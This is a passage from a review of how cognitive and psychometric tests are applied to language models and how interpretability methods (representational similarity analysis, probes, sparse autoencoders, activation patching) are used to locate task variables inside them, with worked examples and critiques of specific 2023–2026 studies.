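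The method clearly favoured separate scores for benchmarks that test whether a model refuses harmful requests and benchmarks that test whether it refuses harmless ones, so it doesn't always favour a single score. A model that refuses everything does well on the first kind and badly on the second. But Desai and colleagues did not remove general ability from the correlations, so reasoning and knowledge might still need separate scores among models that are equally good overall.

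They also found that, among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted correlation about twice as strongly as a shared concept. Psychologists call this a *method effect*. It is a particular risk for cognitive batteries because tasks in the same category often have similar formats. If all the memory tasks require exact lists and all the social ones have two answer options, a "memory factor" could just reflect how well models reproduce lists.

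Sometimes the correlations suggest that a test measures something other than what its name implies. In one question from BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must answer who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, so a developer who reports only BBQ accuracy may be presenting better reasoning as reduced bias.

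### NeuroCognition's three tests

Haznitrama and colleagues built the NeuroCognition benchmark because they thought existing benchmarks overlapped too much. They first analysed the scores of 156 models on ten standard benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75 percent of the variance. Every benchmark loaded above .76 on that factor.

They then adapted three neuropsychological tests:

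- In Raven's Progressive Matrices, the participant works out the pattern in a three-by-three grid and fills in the missing cell. Psychologists use it to measure abstract reasoning.
- In the spatial working memory test, the participant opens boxes one at a time to find a hidden token, which then moves to a box that hasn't held it yet. Good players avoid boxes that they should know are empty.
- In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the participant has to notice when the sorting rule changes.

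Haznitrama and colleagues say the box test measures one part of working memory, selecting and updating information. They don't treat it as a measure of the other part, storage, because the models could see all their earlier moves.

The factor analysis of 156 models doesn't cover these three tests, which only ten models took. Across those ten, the average NeuroCognition score correlated .86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, so the two averages share about 74 percent of their variance. Haznitrama and colleagues take this as validation, but they also argue that their tests measure distinct abilities that the benchmarks miss. The high correlation makes that second claim harder to support.

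Evidence for distinct abilities has to come from the individual tests. The picture version of Raven's matrices hardly correlated with the benchmark average (.09) but correlated .87 with ARC-AGI-2, which also requires abstract reasoning about grids. A test of a distinct reasoning ability should show this pattern, but the .87 comes from only six models, and a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about .2 to .99. The box test correlated .43 with a test of answering questions about long passages, and card sorting correlated .24 with a test of switching between tasks. Neither correlation was statistically significant.

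Haznitrama and colleagues also assume that the text and picture versions of Raven's matrices measure the same construct, because abstract reasoning shouldn't depend on the medium. Models generally did better with text. Nine people who tried the text version got about 44 percent right, compared with a published human average of 81 percent for the pictures. The assumption may still be correct, but it needs to be tested directly by checking whether participants who do well on one version also do well on the other.

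### Games and cognitive operations

Momentè, Suglia and colleagues (2025), in *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests*, looked at whether cognitive tests predict performance in more interactive settings. They gave eight open models two large question-answering benchmarks, a set of dialogue games such as Taboo and Wordle, and existing cognitive tests of abilities such as planning and working memory. Larger models generally did better on both the benchmarks and the games, with a much greater advantage in most of the games. But size didn't explain all the differences, since two models with about 70 billion parameters had similar benchmark results and performed very differently in several games.

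Tests of logical and causal reasoning correlated with both benchmarks and games, while tests of working memory and emotional intelligence correlated significantly only with games. Momentè and colleagues call this analysis speculative. With eight models, one correlation can be significant while another of nearly the same size is not. The working-memory test was the n-back test from Gong, Wan and Wang, and Hu and Lewis later found that weaker models were often doing the wrong task on it. A model that keeps following unfamiliar rules over many turns would do well on both that test and a game, whatever its working memory.

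CogProbe rests on the assumption that abilities are separate. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (AAAI 2026), Cui, Jiang and colleagues divide problem solving into five capabilities and 16 smaller operations, such as factual recall and error correction. They based these on ACT-R, a theory of the mind as a set of interacting modules, and call the components orthogonal, meaning independent of one another. Four experts in cognitive science judged whether each item called only on the intended operation, and the researchers kept the items on which at least three agreed.

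Expert agreement is good evidence about the content of the items, but not that models' scores on the operations vary independently. Cui and colleagues tested only four models, too few for a useful correlation between operations. Four of the operations also use the models' answers to the other tasks, so those scores can't be fully independent of the rest.

A model can score low on a task even if it has the ability the task is meant to test. GPT-4.1 scored 25 percent on classification in English but 86 percent in Chinese and 87 percent in Spanish, although the Chinese and Spanish items were translations of the English ones. A problem with the English prompt or with the scoring is a more likely explanation for the low score than an inability to classify in English.

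### The dispute over human tests

Some researchers conclude that AI systems shouldn't take human tests at all, or at least that nobody should interpret the scores as measures of human traits. In 2019, François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* noted that developers could study the problems in a human intelligence test and program the solutions themselves, as one developer did in the 1960s for a program called ANALOGY. Chollet wanted to use the methods of psychological testing to build new tests for AI that focus on learning new skills.

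Sühr and colleagues object more broadly to giving language models tests validated only on people. In a sample of 470 people, a personality questionnaire item about being inventive had a loading of .60 on the open-mindedness factor, so the factor explained about 36 percent of the variation in answers to that item. When GPT-4 answered the questionnaire 100 times, the loading was .25, and the factor explained about 6 percent.

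The example is weaker than it seems because one model answering 100 times is not much like hundreds of different people. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model this way is open to dispute. CogBattery is a better test of their view because it compares differences between people with differences between models. The low correlation between digit span and n-back in models supports their view. Digit span helps predict how a person will do on n-back, but the same inference is much less safe for a model.

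Their remedy is to develop tests specifically for AI, based on theories of how AI systems differ. These tests will also need to be validated, because the benchmarks that Desai and colleagues and Haznitrama and colleagues analysed were mostly made for AI, and they failed to separate abilities too. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a questionnaire designed for language models, with five factors that include deference and verbosity. The factors were very stable, and 218 of the 240 items kept the same main factor when the researchers averaged each model's repeated answers. Yet the models' descriptions of themselves did not match their behaviour, so the questionnaire had poor predictive validity despite its clear structure.

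Sühr and colleagues list further problems that any new test would have to solve. Researchers haven't agreed whether to treat a model as an individual or a population. It is also unclear what would make a sample of models representative, since many of the thousands on public leaderboards are variants of a few originals, and new models may make an old sample irrelevant.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, worry about the opposite mistake of denying that models have an ability because they fail or succeed in ways people don't. They call one form of it *mechanistic chauvinism*, the assumption that a strategy unlike the human one can't reflect real competence. They argue that competence depends on whether the strategy works on new cases, so a model that has memorised a huge table of sums can't add, but a model that has learned a general method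 can, even if no person adds that way.

CogBattery's results are compatible with this view. Digit span and n-back scores are more weakly related in models than in people, but a model may still be capable of either task. However, some unhuman strategies do fail Millière and Rathkopf's own test, such as Claude's rule in ConceptARC of sorting colours by their code numbers. Evaluators can therefore apply the test by changing the items, without first deciding how humanlike the strategy is.

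Millière and Rathkopf also argue that a model may fail a task for reasons other than lacking the ability, such as too little computation. In one example, an experimental model had to identify whether the glow sticks or the jars were too big in a sentence about putting the sticks into the jars. It ranked the wrong answer higher after a few internal steps and the right one higher after more.

NeuroCognition offers some support for this argument. On the box test, GPT-5's score rose from .63 to .99 when Haznitrama and colleagues added text to the pictures, although the text contained no new information. GPT-5 could evidently keep track of the boxes, so its lower score with pictures alone was a poor measure of that ability. But hints about the possible patterns did not reliably improve scores on Raven's matrices, and automatic notes did not reliably help with the boxes. An evaluator who thinks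 an extra demand might be hiding an ability therefore has to remove the demand and see whether the score improves.

The two positions are more compatible than they sound. Sühr and colleagues object to inferring a human trait from a good score, and Millière and Rathkopf object to inferring the lack of an ability from a bad score or a strange method. They disagree mainly about where to start. Millière and Rathkopf would start from human abilities and revise the categories as evidence comes in, while Sühr and colleagues would start from the ways in which models differ. Human tasks still seem a sensible starting point, because they come with controls and testable theories. But applying the names of human abilities to models' scores requires separate evidence. To justify calling n-back scores "working memory", a researcher could give models of similar size from different families a new task that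 also requires updating information but has a different answer format. If the label is right, the n-back scores should predict performance on the new task better than the models' general level does.

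## Finding the task's variables inside the model

Even a well-validated score can't show what a model represents, so researchers also look for the task's variables in the model's activations. This is easier with a controlled task than with ordinary text, because the task's conditions specify in advance which inputs a model that solves it should represent similarly.

In the 2-back sequences R M R and K M K, the last letter is a target, while in M R R it is a lure. An experimenter can use these sequences to make two predictions before examining a model's activations. If the model represents whether there is a match, its activations should share something at the end of R M R and K M K that is missing at the end of M R R. If it mainly represents the current letter, its activations should be most alike at the end of R M R and M R R.

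Representational similarity analysis (RSA) tests such predictions by comparing activations with one another. A *probe* is a simple classifier or regression trained to predict one variable, such as whether the current letter is a target, from the activations.

### Representational similarity analysis

The researcher first records the activations at a chosen layer and position for every prompt, so that each prompt has one long list of numbers. The next step is to compute how similar the lists are for every pair of prompts, usually with cosine similarity:

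similarity(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

This similarity is 1 if the two lists are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common by this measure. The researcher then builds a second matrix with the similarities that a hypothesis predicts, such as 1 for two prompts that share a concept and 0 for two that don't, and correlates the two matrices, counting each pair of prompts once.

Suppose four prompts illustrate two concepts, opposites (hot → cold) and categories (apple → fruit), each in an open-ended and a multiple-choice format. Four prompts make six pairs, with these invented similarities:

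| Pair of prompts | Similarity | Concept matrix | Format matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites open-ended, categories open-ended | .9 | 0 | 1 |
| Opposites multiple-choice, categories multiple-choice | .9 | 0 | 1 |
| Opposites open-ended, opposites multiple-choice | .3 | 1 | 0 |
| Categories open-ended, categories multiple-choice | .3 | 1 | 0 |
| Opposites open-ended, categories multiple-choice | .2 | 0 | 0 |
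| Opposites multiple-choice, categories open-ended | .2 | 0 | 0 |

A rank correlation replaces each number with its rank, and ties share the average rank. The similarities become 5.5, 5.5, 3.5, 3.5, 1.5 and 1.5. The pairs with the same concept have the middle rank, 3.5, so the correlation with the concept matrix is 0. The correlation with the format matrix is about .87. Format therefore influences which of these activations are alike much more than concept does.

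However, a correlation of 0 doesn't mean that the concept is absent. Among the four pairs that differ in format, those with the same concept are slightly more similar (.3 against .2). A regression that includes both matrices separates the two influences:

similarity = .2 + .1 × same concept + .7 × same format

*Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) compares models with brain recordings using a regression of this kind that includes rival models and nuisance variables together. This approach would also suit most cognitive tasks, because several features of the prompts vary at once.

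Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, ran a full-sized version of the example. They used seven concepts in three formats (open-ended English, open-ended French or Spanish, and multiple choice), with 50 prompts for each combination, for a total of 1,050 prompts and about 550,000 pairs. They scored every attention head in four models by how well its output matched the concept matrix. In Llama 3.1 70B, the combined output of the best-scoring heads grouped prompts mainly by concept. The output of heads chosen for their effect on the answers grouped prompts by format, as in the invented example. Averaging over all heads would have hidden this difference.

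### Slopes, names and activities

*Decoding In-Context Learning* (Yousefi, Betthauser and colleagues, 2023) was an early use of RSA on large language models. It examined what changes inside a model when examples in the prompt improve its answers, using Llama-2 70B and Vicuna 13B, both now long out of date.

In the line-fitting task, each prompt lists points on a straight line, such as (0.86, 22.2), (0.44, 13.8) and (0.63, 17.6), and the model has to complete another, such as (0.49, ?). In this example, the slope is 20 and the answer is 14.8. The task had 256 prompts based on 16 lines, and each prompt gave two to eight complete points. The hypothesis matrix had a 1 wherever two prompts' lines had the same slope.

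As the number of points increased, the models' errors shrank, and the activations matched the slope matrix better in all five layers examined except the first. Yousefi and colleagues also trained a probe to identify which of eight slopes a prompt had. The probe became more accurate with more points, again in every layer except the first, and the models made smaller errors when the probe was more accurate.

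In the reading task, a prompt might state that Patricia is reading a book, Joseph is swimming, and Oliver is doing the same thing as Patricia. It then adds a distracting remark, such as that Oliver and Joseph are neighbours, and asks what Oliver is doing. One hypothesis matrix grouped prompts by the correct activity, another grouped them by the person in the question, and a third combined the two, giving .5 to pairs of prompts that shared only one. Adding a solved example made both models more accurate. It also improved the match with all three matrices in Vicuna, and with the activity and combined matrices in Llama-2.

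For this task, Yousefi and colleagues also measured where the models attended while answering:

attention ratio = average attention to the informative sentence / average attention to the whole prompt

Both averages are per token, so a long sentence has no advantage. The informative sentence here is "Patricia is reading a book". The ratio rose after the solved example, and a higher ratio was associated with correct answers in both models.

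These correlations fit the idea that examples help by improving the model's representation of the task, but they are fairly weak evidence for it. Almost anything that changes as a prompt gets more examples will correlate with accuracy, so a stricter test would compare right and wrong answers among prompts with the same number of examples. The slope probe used only 16 lines, so prompts from the same line could appear in both the training and test sets, and the probe might have learned to identify a line by its typical y values. Testing it on lines left out of training would rule this out. In the reading task, two prompts with the same correct activity also share the words for it, which makes them more alike whether or not the model has worked out the answer. But the prompts shared those words before the solved example was added, so the words don't easily explain why the match improved.

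### Prediction errors in Llama

Slope is a property of the prompt. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for something a learner has to compute, the prediction error that drives reinforcement learning. In a task with several steps, the error has to include what the learner expects to gain later:

prediction error = r + γ × (value of the best next action) − (value of the action just taken)

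Here r is the immediate reward, and γ, set to .99, slightly discounts future rewards. Suppose a learner expects 6 points from going left. It gets no immediate reward but reaches a place where the best action is worth 9 points. The prediction error is 0 + .99 × 9 − 6 = 2.91, so going left was better than expected.

Demircan and colleagues gave Llama 3 70B a simplified two-step task with fixed rewards and no rare transitions. The model went left or right to reach an apple or an orange, then left or right again for points. It often found the best route, while the 8-billion-parameter version stayed near chance. Of three cognitive models, the one that learns from the prediction error described above best fitted the larger model's choices, with a total negative log-likelihood of 2,729. The model that considers only immediate rewards scored 2,864, and the model that repeats frequent choices predicted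 the larger model's choices worse than guessing.

Llama has 8,192 activations at each position in each of its 80 layers, and a single activation often responds to several unrelated things. Demircan and colleagues therefore used a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Its encoder converts the activations into feature values, most of them zero, and its decoder uses those values to reconstruct the original activations. Training minimises

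loss = squared reconstruction error + β × total feature activity

The second term penalises active features, and β sets how strong the penalty is. If the method works, each feature stands for one recognisable thing. The researchers trained a separate autoencoder for each layer and task, then checked which features correlated with the variables in their learning model.

A feature in layer 34 matched the prediction error best, with a correlation of .58. Its activation jumped when rewards or routes changed unexpectedly. When the researchers set it to zero, Llama earned fewer points and its choices fitted the learning model less well. The fit didn't worsen when they zeroed the feature in the same layer that had the lowest correlation with the prediction error. When they held the prediction-error feature at −10, later activations tracked both values and prediction errors less closely.

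In a second task, Llama read the moves of a simulated learner in a five-by-five grid and predicted the learner's next move. Llama predicted the same moves better when the prompt included the true rewards than when it included random ones, so it was using the rewards and not only the sequence of moves. Four features in later layers correlated with the prediction error at .75 or higher. Deactivating them clearly reduced Llama's accuracy, while deactivating poorly correlated features had little effect.

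The third task had no rewards. Llama read a walk through a hidden network of 15 words, arranged in three groups, and had to predict the next word. Demircan and colleagues compared a learner that counts how often each word directly follows another with one that uses prediction errors to learn which words tend to appear over the longer run. Llama's features matched the long-run variables better than they matched the counts (.62 against .49), and they matched the prediction errors much better than a measure of surprise based on the counts (.60 against .18). A variant of RSA led to the same conclusion. Deactivating the best prediction-error feature reduced accuracy from 24.3 percent, near the best possible score of about 25 percent, to 18.9 percent.

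This is considerably better evidence than a correlation alone, because the learning model predicted what would happen when the researchers changed the feature. But they searched thousands of features across 80 layers for the highest correlation, so that correlation is likely to be an overestimate unless they measure it again on new runs. The control feature may also have been nearly inactive, in which case setting it to zero would change little whatever it represented. An equally active feature that tracked something else would be a better control.

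### Do sparse autoencoders find real features?

A sparse autoencoder always produces features, whether or not the model uses anything like them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four types of autoencoder on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as seems to be the case in real models, three types found only 7 to 9 percent of the features and the best found 43 percent. All four still accounted for 71 percent of the variance in the activations, which looks like a good result even though they missed most of the features.

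They also trained autoencoders on real models while holding key parts of the autoencoders at or near random values. These did almost as well as normal autoencoders on three common tests: .87 against .90 for how interpretable the features were, .69 against .72 for how well individual features identified concepts, and .73 against .72 for editing the model's behaviour. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead. Although a random model has learned nothing, its autoencoders' scores were similar to those for trained models in many settings.

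Demircan and colleagues compared features with a variable they had specified beforehand, so they didn't rely on these scores. But a partly random autoencoder might also contain a feature that correlates at .58 with prediction error. Repeating the whole search, including the deactivation, with such an autoencoder would show how much the learned features add.

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, searched for similar variables without an autoencoder. They trained a probe to estimate, from a model's activations, the chance that its answer to a maths problem would be correct, and selected the 1 percent of activations that mattered most to the probe. Setting these to zero in one layer at a time reduced accuracy from 75.2 percent to 20.3 percent, averaged over four layers. As a control, they zeroed activations selected by a probe for an unrelated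 variable, the next token, and accuracy was 76.4 percent. Xu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary, partly because the selected activations may overlap with those that are unusually large.

*Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (Hu, 2025) used a standard paradigm, the Stroop task, with pictures that each contained two colour words. People do better on a conflicting Stroop item if the previous one also conflicted, and 12 of 13 models showed the same pattern. To find the features involved in one small model, Hu kept the second word conflicting and subtracted feature activity after an agreeing first word from activity after a conflicting one. Removing the resulting group of features raised errors on the second word from 2.5 to 20.8 percent after a conflicting word, and from 17.5 to 59.2 percent after an agreeing one.

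Removing these features hardly affected items whose word and colour agreed. A model can get those items right just by reading the word, so this result doesn't show that the features handle conflict specifically. Rows of coloured X's would be a better control here too. After the removal, the model also sometimes answered "ink" instead of a colour, which suggests more general damage.

### A probe that learns the variable itself

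A probe can be accurate even if the model never computed the variable. Suppose the activations contain the current letter and the letter two places back, but the model hasn't compared them. A flexible probe, such as a small neural network, could learn to compare them and identify matches correctly. Researchers usually guard against this with a linear probe, which only adds up weighted activations and can't compare two letters stored separately.

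Even a linear probe can fit accidental patterns when it has thousands of activations to work with. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a control that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on random labels and calculates its *selectivity*:

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels

A probe that detects targets with 90 percent accuracy but learns arbitrary labels with 85 percent accuracy has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its 90 percent accuracy is poor evidence that the model represents targets. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports a much larger difference. On a task that requires tracking whether a count is odd or even, real probes were at least 99.97 percent accurate, while control probes stayed within 0.2 points of the 50 percent baseline.

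The choice of control labels affects selectivity. Researchers often give each word a fixed random label, so that a probe can apply it to new sentences. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports that selectivity was negative for two grammatical variables because a word's identity was easier to read from the activations than its grammar. Selectivity could also be negative in the n-back task if the control label depended only on the current letter. This would mean that letters are easy to read, but the model might still represent matches.

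### Confounded conditions

Random labels don't help if the real variable always varies with something else. If every target in an n-back test appeared late in the sequence, a probe could detect targets by their position alone, and RSA would have the same problem. The best solution is to vary position and target status independently. Where this isn't possible, researchers can shuffle the labels among items at the same position, as *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does. A control probe trained on the shuffled labels can learn only how common each label is at each position, so any advantage of the real probe must come from something other than position.

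Stories bring more confounds. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which probes models for psychological variables in short stories, varies the phrasing and the characters. It leaves some types of scenario out of the training set, so that recognising workplace disputes, for example, doesn't help a probe on the held-out types. The study also compares its probes with classifiers that use only features of the words.

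Such a comparison can change the conclusion. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), probes seemed to detect from a model's activations whether its written conclusions were correct. But in one model, ten visible features of the answers, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness better (AUROC of at least .947) than the probes did (at most .837). Wrong answers were often fragments, which a reader could spot from the text alone.

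Two recent studies built these controls into the task. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) gave 11 models statements such as "Alice has daughter Beth" and "Beth has daughter Carol" and asked about relationships the statements left out. They used new names on every trial, and the larger models could also do the task with random three-letter strings. They then swapped activations between prompts and found that the models represented a person's place in the family separately from the name, and that word order couldn't explain this.

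Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, used a pattern-completion task that people had also done, in which A A A B A A A continues with B. For their representational similarity analysis (RSA), they presented eight patterns in German words, English words and symbols, with open-ended and multiple-choice answers. One matrix marked which prompts shared a pattern, and a control matrix marked which shared an alphabet. A head that responded mainly to German words would match the alphabet matrix rather than the pattern matrix.

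### The choice of layer and pooling

A researcher also has to decide which layer to examine and how to get one list of activations from a prompt with many tokens. One option is *pooling*, which takes the average or the maximum of each activation over all the tokens. With 80 layers and two ways of pooling, there are 160 possible analyses, and about eight of them will be significant at the usual 5 percent level even if the model doesn't represent the variable.

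*Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) repeats its RSA for every layer and pooling method and reports only the best result for each model. This makes every model look closer to the brain than a setting chosen in advance would, and gives models with more layers more chances at a high score, though it may be adequate for a rough comparison. A researcher can avoid this bias by choosing the layer on one set of items and reporting the result on another. Yousefi and colleagues instead reported several layers and both kinds of pooling. The match with the slope matrix was generally lower with averages but still improved as they added points.

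For many tasks it's better not to pool activations. The 2-back answer changes with every letter, so an average over the whole sequence would mix targets with non-targets. Demircan and colleagues always recorded activations at the same word or punctuation mark, which also kept differences between tokens from being mistaken for differences in the variable.

### Information the model doesn't use

A probe can pass all these checks and still find information that does not affect the model's answer. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish three meanings of the claim that a system represents something. Researchers may mean that the system's internal state carries the information, that it carries the information in a form the system could easily use, or that the information affects what the system does. An accurate linear probe is evidence that the information is present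 in an easily usable form, but not that the model uses it.

Gong trained linear probes to distinguish targets from lures in 15 models performing the n-back task, using separate sequences for training and testing. Both kinds of item repeat an earlier letter, so the probes had to detect where that letter was. At 2-back, the median AUROC was 1.00 for the probes at the best of nine depths and .63 for the models' preference for answering "match". When a model answered "match" to a lure, the probe still identified the item as a lure in a median of 95 percent of cases.

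As expected, the probes were at chance on the models' input, because at that stage the activations at the current letter contain nothing about earlier letters. The models must therefore have computed the information in later layers. The comparison favours the probe somewhat, since Gong trained it on exactly this distinction, whereas the models had only instructions and three solved sequences, but the information is still present in the activations. *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models* (Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues, 2026) found that models store several items in overlapping form and have to suppress the irrelevant ones to answer correctly, which fits the interference account of these errors.

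Pinier and colleagues found a similar gap in Llama 3.1 70B. Removing 130 attention heads that attended to repeated items lowered the model's accuracy by 5.5 percentage points. A classifier could still identify the pattern from the outputs of later heads with 100 percent accuracy, so the drop didn't come from losing that information.

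## Testing whether the model uses what it represents

A probe can find information that the model's answer doesn't reflect, as Gong's did, so researchers also have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes. In *activation patching*, they replace activations from one run with those from another. In *ablation*, they remove a component's contribution.

### Patching and ablation step by step

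Take the 2-back sequences R M R, which ends in a target, and K M R, which doesn't. To patch an attention head, a researcher would:

1. run the model on R M R (the clean run) and save the head's output at the last letter;
2. run it on K M R (the corrupted run) and record the probability of MATCH;
3. run K M R again with the saved output in place of the head's own, letting the model compute everything after that as usual;
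4. compare the two probabilities of MATCH for K M R.

causal effect = P(answer | corrupted prompt, head patched) − P(answer | corrupted prompt)

If the correct answer to the clean prompt is MATCH, and the patch raises its probability from .05 in the corrupted run to .65, the head's causal effect is .60. Researchers average this effect over many pairs of prompts.

How we interpret the effect depends on the choice of prompts. The head may have carried the conclusion that the letters match, or only the earlier letter, R, which a later layer then compared with the current one. Patching from K M K into K M R would distinguish the two. The letter two places back is K in both sequences, so patching a head that carries only that letter would change nothing, while patching one that carries the conclusion would still push the model towards MATCH.

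In an ablation, the researcher runs the model on R M R but replaces the head's output with zero, or with its average over many prompts. If the probability of MATCH falls sharply, the model seems to rely on the head.

Patching a component's clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the answer while the rest of the model works normally, and ablating it tests whether it is necessary. A component can be sufficient but unnecessary, because another may do the same job when it is missing. An ablation that has no effect is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't normally use the component.

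An ablation with a large effect can also mislead, because the model may have lost the instructions or the ability to write a sensible word, rather than just the letter two places back. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, point out that activations are seldom zero in normal use. Setting them to zero gives later layers unusual input, which can lower performance even if the component has nothing to do with the task. Replacing activations with their averages reduces this problem, and replacing them with activations from another real prompt avoids it. An intervention is most convincing when it produces a particular wrong answer that the researcher predicted, because general damage is unlikely to do that.

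### Heads that match a concept and heads that produce the answer

Opiełka and colleagues used RSA to score attention heads by how well they grouped prompts by concept across three formats. The researchers also measured the same heads' causal effects.

For the causal score, a clean prompt might give the examples hot → cold and big → small and ask for the partner of "clean" ("dirty"). The corrupted prompt would instead give house → cold and eagle → small, which are not opposites. Opiełka and colleagues measured how much inserting each head's average output from clean prompts raised the probability of "dirty" on the corrupted prompt. The table shows how many heads ranked near the top by both scores. The last column shows how many heads the two top-100 lists would share by chance, given the number of heads in each model.

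| Model | Top 5 | Top 20 | Top 50 | Top 100 | Top 100 by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 12 | 28 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 15 | 39 | 13 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 3 | 13 | 2 |

The top 100 heads in the two rankings overlapped more than chance would predict in all four models. But only a few heads had a measurable causal effect, and the two rankings shared almost none of their highest-ranked heads.

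Patching within one format might favour heads tied to that format, so Opiełka and colleagues also patched between formats in Llama 3.1 70B. In all six combinations, the five heads with the largest effects included at least one of the original top five causal heads and none of the top five concept heads. This is weak evidence about multiple-choice prompts, because no head patched into them from another format had an average effect above .02. The largest effect, .41, came from patching from French open-ended prompts into English ones.

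They then tested whether either kind of head could steer the model. They added up the outputs of the top heads, multiplied the sum by a constant, and added the result to the model's activations. Each test prompt contained three examples of one concept, then two translations from English to French, then a new word. Models usually continued translating. When the concept was opposites and the new word was "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave a probability of 49 percent to the start of the French translation and 2 percent to "sweet". The table shows which token's probability rose the most, in percentage points, when they steered the model towards opposites.

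| Format that supplied the heads' outputs | Causal heads | Concept heads |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| French, open-ended | start of a French word for "sweet", +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

Across concepts, the causal heads generally had a larger effect when the formats matched, while the concept heads had a more consistent effect when they didn't. The concept heads can therefore influence an answer, even though patching didn't identify them. Patching probably missed them because it has to restore a relation that the corrupted prompt doesn't show, whereas the steering prompts already contained examples of it. When the prompt had no examples, the concept heads had very little effect. The best results also required multiplying their outputs by 10 or 15, so steering doesn't show that the model normally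 relies on them.

A close match between activations and a hypothesis is therefore a poor guide to which components produce the answer. The heads with the largest causal effects depended heavily on format, but from RSA alone, a researcher could easily have credited the models' success to a format-independent representation of opposites. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the concept heads may detect the relation while other heads apply it, or that the concept heads may be a backup. Removing each set of heads separately, and then both together, would help to distinguish these explanations.

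### Swapping a name in a family tree

Qin and colleagues used patching to study how models store relationships, without first identifying the heads responsible. Their family-tree item reads "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol", and a question about it might be whether Alice is Carol's grandmother.

The 11 models had 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The 14 relational settings also included orderings by age or height, genes that activate or repress each other, and equality between variables. Each condition had 50 trials. The main example is Gemma 3 27B on family trees.

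In each experiment, they recorded every layer's activations at the words of the two statements and combined parts from different prompts into what they call a mosaic. They then asked the model a question that it had to answer from the mosaic. Unlike a probe, this test detects only information that the model can use.

The first mosaic tested how models connect names and relationships. A second prompt, the donor, read "Daisy has daughter Eve. Eve has daughter Fiona." Qin and colleagues replaced the activations at the first "Beth" with those at the first "Eve". If models store a relationship as a label on a person, Eve's activations contain something like "has mother Daisy", and the model should name Daisy as Eve's mother. If they store the family's structure separately and attach names to it, Eve should take Beth's place in the family, and the model should name Alice as her mother.

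The model answered Alice, and the probability of Daisy barely rose. Unexpectedly, the model also treated Carol as Eve's daughter and still identified her as Alice's granddaughter. The second statement still had Beth's activations, so a model that linked the two statements only through a shared name should have lost the connection. Qin and colleagues concluded that the activations mark the daughter in the first statement and the mother in the second as the same person, whatever her name. When asked for Alice's daughter, the model split its probability between Beth and Eve, which makes sense if both names are attached to one place in the family.

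The model might instead have stored only the order of the words and worked out the relationships when it read the question. To test this, Qin and colleagues swapped the position information of Alice and Beth. If the model relied on word order, the swap should have made it treat Alice as Beth's daughter, but its answers hardly changed.

### Moving a person to another role

If names and roles are separate, the simplest way for a model to combine them is addition:

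activations for a person ≈ name part + role part

Subtracting Daisy's activations as a grandmother from her activations as a granddaughter should then cancel her name and leave only the change of role. Qin and colleagues calculated this *role-swap vector* from two donor prompts, one with Daisy at the top of the family and one with her at the bottom:

role-swap vector = activations(Daisy, granddaughter) − activations(Daisy, grandmother)

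They added the vector to Alice's activations and subtracted it from Carol's. If names and roles combine by addition, the model should now treat Carol as the grandmother and Alice as the granddaughter. If the model instead has a separate code for each pairing of name and role, a vector calculated from Daisy shouldn't work for anyone else.

The model behaved as if Alice and Carol had exchanged roles. Most models and settings gave similar results, and the only exceptions were in the tasks about orderings. Qin and colleagues suspect that the words after each name also carry information about the person's role. The edit left those words unchanged, so the model may have received conflicting information.

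### Combining relationships in advance or on demand

A model could work out that Carol is Alice's granddaughter while it reads the statements, or it could store two separate links and combine them when a question requires it. To find out which, Qin and colleagues used the donor prompt "Alice has mother Beth. Beth has daughter Carol", in which Carol is Alice's sister. They kept the original activations for the first statement and replaced those for "has daughter Carol" in the second statement with the donor's.

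The words whose activations are replaced are the same in both prompts. But if the model combines relationships in advance, the donor's activations for Carol reflect her place in the other family, and the model should treat her as Alice's sister. If it stores separate links, those activations encode only that Carol is Beth's daughter, and the model should still treat her as Alice's granddaughter.

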